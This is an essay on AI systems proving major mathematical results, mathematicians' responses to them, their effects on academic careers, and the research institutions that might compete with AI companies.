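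An AI company that only wants to show what its model can do doesn't need those later steps. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They also object to rushed announcements that fail to credit earlier work. More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September. Mathematicians had started organising before the Navier–Stokes result. In June, the International Mathematical Union endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which also called for action on AI in mathematical research.

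A proof can show that a statement is true long before anyone can satisfyingly explain why. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, which a computer checked. About twenty years later, another team cut the cases to 633 but still needed a computer.

Work on the Riemann proof is moving faster, and Anthropic's staff produced a much shorter version within days. A shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer, though, and two weeks is too little time to know whether number theorists will get new ideas from it.

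In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that explanations matter even to people who only want answers, because without understanding a subject they can't work out what they need to know about it. ("Technical debt" is a programmers' term for shortcuts that create extra work later.)

Timothy Gowers of Cambridge, also a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics was in crisis but didn't sign the declaration. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he explains that some mathematicians solve problems to understand mathematics better, while others value understanding because it helps them solve problems. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he didn't want to tell people who care most about solving problems, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. Gowers has contacts at OpenAI and free access to its models, but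 the company has never paid him.

He does agree that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's last theorem for cubes by looking at the gaps between them. The cubes 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64 have gaps of 1, 7, 19 and 37. The gaps between those numbers are 6, 12 and 18, which rise by 6 each time. He noticed that a similar pattern holds for every power. This didn't lead to a proof, but he understood the topic much better when he studied it later.

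This story also weakens one of the medallists' worries. Gowers learned from the problem even though Euler had proved the theorem for cubes more than 200 years earlier, and students can likewise still learn from problems that a machine has solved. But they may find it harder to stay motivated, and they are much less likely to get a publication from the work.

Nguyen predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't fully understood, and that no individual can fully understand the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages. He compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, a great scientific challenge that GPS has since made trivial.

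The longitude comparison works only if people just want the answer. Sailors needed to know where they were and didn't much mind how they found out, but many mathematicians care mainly about how an answer is reached. The classification of finite simple groups is a better example, but it doesn't entirely support Nguyen. A team has spent decades writing a simpler proof, partly because so few people understand the original.

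M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but thinks they should have used the declaration to demand changes in universities. He argues that it would be strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for producing it well.

Mathematicians at first learned little from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which is some early evidence of harm. But this is a loss only if people would otherwise have found a more instructive proof in a reasonable time, and nobody had found one in decades of trying. Buckmaster and Alpöge later proved the version without a force, using a strategy that Tao considered clear, so at least in this case a company's announcement didn't stop other people from doing work that mathematicians could learn from.

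### What happens to students and careers?

If AI can produce hard proofs easily, mathematicians will need another way to show how good they are. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, note that journals, prizes, careers and PhD programmes all developed before this was possible, under what Tao has called "proof scarcity". A difficult proof used to be strong evidence of ability, but it will be much weaker evidence if a hiring committee can't tell how much of the work an AI model did.

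The Harvard summit recommended that mathematicians stop giving most of the credit for a result to whoever proves it first, especially when an AI tool could have found the argument with little work. Departments would give more credit for good questions, clear explanations and software that others use. They would also value the expertise a student gains by proving a result independently, even if an AI system has also proved it.

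These are sensible changes, but they would make hiring harder. A committee can easily see who published first, but it has to read an explanation carefully to tell whether it is any good. Professors who already lose a lot of time to administration may not want to do this for hundreds of applicants.

In September, 42 mathematicians who were fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, asking him to declare an AI "emergency", according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). They were worried mainly about humanity rather than their own profession. AI executives had warned of a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. The mathematicians added that in three months they had seen the leading models go from roughly the level of a strong student to solving problems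 at the forefront of research.

Another 500 mathematicians later endorsed the letter, according to Luckhurst's *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (2026). A meeting followed on 29 October, with about 300 people at the society's London headquarters and at least 700 more online. Ben Green, one of the organisers, said there was potential for a golden age of mathematics but that "much of what we value is under threat", as Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026) reports. The Royal Society's description of the meeting, which Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026) reproduces, lists publishing, recognition and early-career researchers among the topics and mentions a range of views about how mathematicians should respond.

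It is too early to know whether fewer people will apply for doctorates. Most American programmes take applications in December and January, so the first round since the Navier–Stokes result isn't over. For now, the evidence is mostly what young mathematicians say about their own plans. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) collected anonymous answers from graduate students and postdocs because they thought this group had the most at stake. Such surveys can show what people fear, but people with strong opinions are more likely to respond.

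Gowers leads a group that tries to get computers to prove theorems by studying how humans do it. Language models learned to prove theorems without insights from that research, so the group has already lost one of its main motivations. Gowers still thinks the work is interesting and valuable.

Across science, AI may be narrowing what people study. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the AI papers as a whole covered a nearly 5% narrower range of topics, probably because AI works best where there are already plenty of data. The study covers AI tools in general, which many academics use, so it doesn't show that people abandon a topic after a company gets there first.

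### Who can examine the companies' systems?

Chandar and Frazier (2026) argue in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society needs experts outside the companies to govern what the companies build. Knowledge of AI is becoming concentrated in what they call the "Silicon Tower", whose researchers can use models months ahead of the public ones. OpenAI estimates that agents at the company do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. Academics who have never used such systems will find it hard to judge what the systems can do or how they might fail.

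Researchers have good measurements of how academics move to companies, but not of how this affects scrutiny of companies' results. Academics have continued to find serious problems in those results. For example, Cheetham and Seshadri questioned the usefulness of DeepMind's crystals, and Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof didn't match its Lean proof. They could do so because the companies had published enough for others to check.

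Experts who join a company can still scrutinize its models, much more closely than any outsider can, and may be able to fix the problems they find. But their employer decides which findings become public. Three former DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times in 2025 that the company was especially reluctant to publish papers that made its Gemini models look worse than rival models.

Experts with no ties to the companies are also getting harder to find. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states that none of the fellows who wrote it had any significant involvement with AI companies. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) explained that the public often suspects the companies of hype, and that mathematicians could see the speed of progress for themselves. Excluding people with industry ties made the letter more credible, but it meant that Tao,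 one of the mathematicians who knew most about the technology, couldn't sign it even though he supported it. He had worked with the AI industry and, according to Howlett (2026) in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

Keeping more experts at universities would solve only part of the problem, because they still couldn't examine training data that companies keep private.

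## Can other kinds of institution match the companies?

Companies differ from universities in compute, engineers, length of funding and career rules all at once, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Some other institutions differ from universities in only one or two of these ways and can serve as rough experiments. The table shows how each differs from an ordinary academic group.

| Institution | More compute? | Own engineers? | Longer funding? | Different career rules? |
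|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Protein Design | Some | Some | Partly, through gifts | Hardly |
| Janelia | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes, no tenure |
| Arc Institute | Yes, with Nvidia's help | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Focused research organizations | Varies | Yes | Yes, but with an end date | Yes |
| CERN | Yes | Yes | Yes, for decades | Shared authorship |
| Public computing | Yes | Few | No | No |
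| OpenAI's free access | Use of models only | Partly, through AI agents | No | No |

### A university institute with large gifts

David Baker's Institute for Protein Design opened at the University of Washington in 2012. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it about $11 million, and in 2019 a group of donors called the Audacious Project added $45 million over five years. Spread over five years, the two gifts come to about $11 million a year, enough to pay 75 engineers $150,000 each. Baker also had ordinary grants and long-term funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI).

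Baker's own group has had more than 100 members, most of them students and postdocs, as in any academic group. It produced RoseTTAFold and RFdiffusion, and its work won Baker half a Nobel Prize. The institute also designed the core of a COVID-19 vaccine that South Korea approved in 2022, and its researchers have started more than 20 companies. A large, well-funded group can evidently do some of the best work in its field even when most of its members have ordinary academic careers.

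But the institute lost to DeepMind in 2020 despite these gifts, and Baker was a leader in protein design long before the institute existed. The institute also has trouble keeping people. Xaira Therapeutics, a drug company that Baker co-founded, started in 2024 with more than $1 billion, nearly 20 times the two gifts combined. It hired several of the researchers who had built the group's design tools.

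### Institutes without grant applications

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute opened the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia in 2006, after spending about $500 million to build it. Its founders modeled it partly on Bell Labs. Scientists there lead small groups, don't teach and don't apply for outside grants. They have renewable terms of about five years instead of tenure, and they share a staff of engineers and instrument makers.

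This arrangement has worked well for tools that take years to perfect. A Janelia team engineered GCaMP6, a family of proteins that light up when a brain cell is active, which neuroscientists now use worldwide. In 2020 Janelia and Google published a wiring diagram of about 25,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. Google wrote the software that traced the neurons, so even a rich institute relied on a company for some of the engineering.

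In 2024, a consortium led from Princeton University mapped the whole fly brain, about 139,000 neurons. Janelia supplied the microscope images, which would have been the hardest data for a university to collect. Hundreds of scientists and volunteers corrected errors in the computer's output, and academics in ordinary university jobs finished the project.

The biologists Silvana Konermann and Patrick Hsu founded the Arc Institute in Palo Alto in 2021 with the technology executive Patrick Collison, using more than $650 million from donors. Its core scientists get renewable eight-year funding and can keep posts at Stanford, Berkeley or the University of California, San Francisco. Professional staff run its shared technology centres.

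In 2025 Arc and its partners released Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. Scientists at Arc and Stanford also used Evo models to design complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. They tested about 300, and 16 produced working viruses.

Arc could train Evo 2 because Nvidia joined the project and provided more than 2,000 H100 chips, over a thousand times the computing power of the typical setup in academic language research. Arc's example therefore shows that a non-profit can build a large scientific model quickly, but not that long-term funding would have been enough without the chips.

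### Focused research organizations

A focused research organization (FRO) is a non-profit team with one technical goal and a fixed lifespan. A typical FRO has 10 to 30 full-time staff and $20 million to $50 million for three to seven years, according to Marblestone and Gamick in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*. In 2021 they founded Convergent Research, the non-profit that launches most FROs.

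The FRO model is meant for tools and data that many scientists need but nobody has a good reason to produce. Building them takes too much coordinated engineering for students who need first-author papers, and giving them away earns too little for a company. FRO staff are salaried, like company staff, and don't face a tenure decision.

The clearest success is Lean. Leonardo de Moura began the language at Microsoft in 2013, and university mathematicians and volunteers built most of its library. In August 2023 he and Sebastian Ullrich set up the Lean FRO to develop the software full-time, with money from the Simons and Sloan foundations among others. By 2025 it had a team of about 20. AI companies then used Lean to check almost all of their famous proofs of 2026. A small non-profit couldn't have produced those proofs, but they would have been much harder to verify without its software.

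Other results are less settled. Marblestone said in the Federation of American Scientists' *Team Science needs Teamwork* in December 2025 that Convergent had launched ten FROs and they had already made proteomics, the large-scale measurement of proteins, 27 times more cost-effective. He leads Convergent, so outside users will have to confirm how much the tools help. The brain-mapping group E11 Bio aims to cut the cost of tracing neural wiring a hundredfold but has not yet done so.

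Few FROs have reached the end of their planned lives. A small number have become longer-lasting non-profits, and one has led to a large company. Forest Neurotech developed ultrasound devices for reading brain activity, and its leaders helped found Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company. *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced OpenAI's backing. Merge Labs may be the fastest way to get the devices to patients, but a technology that donors funded as a public good now has investors who expect a return.

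Marblestone and Gamick expected to set precise targets years ahead, as in military research contracts, but found the science too unpredictable. They now fix the final goal and revise the nearer ones several times a year. Hiring went better than they feared, though FROs still struggle to match technology companies' pay for some senior jobs.

They estimate that science has perhaps 100 to 200 problems suited to an FRO. At $20 million to $50 million each, funding them all would cost $2 billion to $10 billion. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend about $2 billion a day on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026, so this would equal one to five days of their spending. The main limit on FROs therefore seems to be donors' willingness to pay rather than what society can afford.

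Britain has begun to fund FROs. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency helped launch two in April 2026, one for mapping connections in living brains and one for ecological data, according to Convergent Research (2026).

### The American plan for independent teams

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is planning something similar on a larger scale. APS News (2026) reports that Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had proposed 25 independent "X-Labs", each with $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. That would have cost between $1.75 billion and $8.75 billion. In May 2026 NSF announced $1.5 billion over ten years, an average of $150 million a year, which would support three labs at $50 million each or 15 at $10 million each.

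Teams first get up to $1.5 million for nine to twelve months of planning. The best then receive $10 million to $50 million a year for two to three years, with a possible extension. NSF's original call required the labs to control their own hiring, pay, spending and patents, and to make decisions "in days not weeks". Lab leaders must normally work full-time. Few professors could meet these terms without leaving their posts or taking long leave, which is a setback for anyone who hopes to get tenure later. The Federation of American Scientists suggests giving tenured faculty temporary appointments and placing students in the labs while their universities still receive tuition.

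NSF pays an X-Labs team only after it completes an agreed milestone. Teams can renegotiate milestones, but this is still close to the method that Convergent found too rigid. The rules also exclude technologies that already attract a lot of private investment. X-Labs are therefore supposed to work where companies are absent, and will provide little evidence on whether a public team could outperform a company working on the same problem.

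R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* notes that, as of the summer, NSF had not yet written the criteria for choosing which teams get the large awards. NSF had also stopped treating its listed conditions for independence as strict rules. The planning phase was due to start in December 2026. By then NSF had announced five topics, including quantum hardware and AI for physical systems, and was still scheduling webinars for applicants to the last of them in January 2027.

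### Sharing credit among thousands

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, organises research on a much larger scale. European governments founded it in 1954 and pay most of its budget of well over a billion Swiss francs a year. It employs about 2,700 people, many of them engineers and technicians. More than 12,000 scientists employed by universities and institutes elsewhere also use its machines.

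In July 2012 two teams at CERN, ATLAS and CMS, announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted in 1964. Each team's paper had about 3,000 authors, listed alphabetically. New members of ATLAS qualify as authors by doing technical work for the experiment, such as maintaining part of the detector, usually for about a year. After that, their names go on every paper. A student who calibrates an instrument gets the same formal credit as the person who makes the final plot, so members have much less reason to hide unfinished work.

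Hiring committees can't learn much from a name on a list of 3,000 authors, so they rely on letters from colleagues and on who has led which working groups. This favours people senior physicists know well. This way of assigning credit also doesn't carry over to prizes. The 2013 Nobel Prize for the Higgs particle went to two theorists, François Englert and Peter Higgs, and to none of the experimenters.

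CERN kept some competition by building two detectors and having separate teams analyse the data. Protein researchers could in principle have organised themselves the same way, with shared authorship and two rival teams. But unlike the physicists, they didn't depend on one shared instrument, so a funder would probably have had to make joint work a condition of funding.

### Public computers, ordinary careers

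Governments have more often tried to supply computers than to change academic careers. In 2023 an American task force proposed a National AI Research Resource costing $2.6 billion over six years. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* called this modest compared with industry spending. The proposed budget averages $433 million a year, which would be less than 1% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026.

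NSF began with a much smaller pilot in January 2024, using computing time and other resources from government agencies and companies. The pilot had supported more than 600 projects by late 2025, when NSF offered up to $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre. It is useful for the many researchers who need dozens of chips for a few weeks, but it doesn't provide enough computing power to train a leading model. In Canada, according to Brookings, academic requests for GPUs grew 25-fold from 2013, and the national platform could meet only about 20% of them.

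Europe and Britain have bought large supercomputers. JUPITER in Germany, inaugurated in September 2025, has about 24,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025, has 5,448. If each chip is roughly equal to an H100, the two together have less than 2% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and scientists in many fields have to share them.

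In September 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion parameters, trained on as many as 4,096 chips at the national supercomputing centre. They published the weights, code and training data. Its developers compared it with Meta's Llama 3 from 2024, so it was more than a year behind the companies when it came out. That is a respectable result for an academic team, and the openness is valuable, but the gap suggests that a few thousand chips are not enough to catch up.

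The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission may come closer to company scale. A presidential order created it in November 2025 to connect the department's supercomputers, scientific data and AI models. The department's 17 national laboratories already employ permanent scientists and engineers who can use the new compute. One of them, Argonne, plans a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million in initial funding and agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The programme is only a year old, so it is too early to expect discoveries, and it depends partly on companies it might otherwise compete with.

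### Free access to a company's models

OpenAI started giving academics free access to its models in July 2026. Its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* announced accounts for 10,000 researchers that summer and a plan to reach 100,000 through 2027, as part of a $250 million commitment to outside science. Each account lasted a year and roughly matched a $200-a-month subscription, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026).

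In November the company doubled the target to 200,000 people, but with a cheaper plan for the new recipients. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* offered 50,000 new grants for ChatGPT Plus, each covering a researcher and up to two collaborators. Plus has normally cost $20 a month. At these prices, the 100,000 accounts in the original plan would be worth $240 million a year, and 150,000 Plus accounts would be worth $36 million.

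Either plan could help a professor write code, search earlier papers or check an argument, but neither provides the thousands of agents or the unreleased model that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. When it launched the scheme, OpenAI wrote that its strategy for scientific problems was not to "try to solve them all ourselves". About five weeks later, its staff set agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem.

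A company can also withdraw what it gives. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, an early coding model that about a hundred research papers had used. After complaints, it kept the model available to approved researchers. That was a reasonable fix, but it depended on the company's goodwill. In its July announcement, OpenAI made no promise beyond 2027.

Researchers who study AI itself want the weights and training data, partly so that they can repeat an experiment after a company changes or retires a model. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic say they restrict the weights to prevent misuse. This is a serious reason, because nobody can take back a dangerous model once copies are public. But a company could keep the weights private and still let researchers repeat experiments, by signing a contract to run a given version for ten years or by placing a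 copy in a secure public laboratory. OpenAI did something like the latter in 2025, when it installed one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

### Would the same people have succeeded anywhere?

Baker's institute, Janelia and CERN have existed long enough to produce important results. Arc and the oldest FROs have promising early results, while X-Labs and the Genesis Mission are too new to judge. But we can't tell whether the design of these institutions caused the good results, because most of them choose their scientists very carefully.

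Eric Betzig was working at Janelia when he won a share of the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a microscope that shows finer detail than the wavelength of light would normally allow. He and Harald Hess had built the first version in Hess's living room in 2005, before the campus opened. The invention therefore can't count as proof that Janelia's rules work, though Janelia deserves credit for recognising Betzig and supporting his later work.

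The choice of problem causes the same difficulty. Marblestone advises against starting an FRO for anything that an existing institution could do with more money. If FROs follow that advice, they and university groups will work on different kinds of problem, so comparing them will be unfair to one side or the other.

A lottery would solve this, and OpenAI has run one. According to the company, it received more than 13,000 applications in its first round, for up to 65,000 accounts, and chose the first 10,000 at random from eligible applicants. Comparing the winners' later papers with the losers' would give a fair estimate of the effect of free access, although some losers will have bought subscriptions or received grants in later rounds. So far the company has published a study of more than 1,800 scientists who used ChatGPT. The study, *Science at the Frontier*, reports that 98% of those surveyed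 expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Their answers measure enthusiasm and can't show how much more they discovered.

A foundation could run the same kind of test on careers by shortlisting 40 scientists for long appointments and choosing 20 of them by lot. The main problem would be the small sample. If the appointments tripled the chance of a breakthrough from 5% to 15%, the 20 chosen scientists would together make three breakthroughs on average and the other 20 would make one, a difference that luck alone could easily produce. A convincing trial would need a few hundred scientists and take a decade or more.
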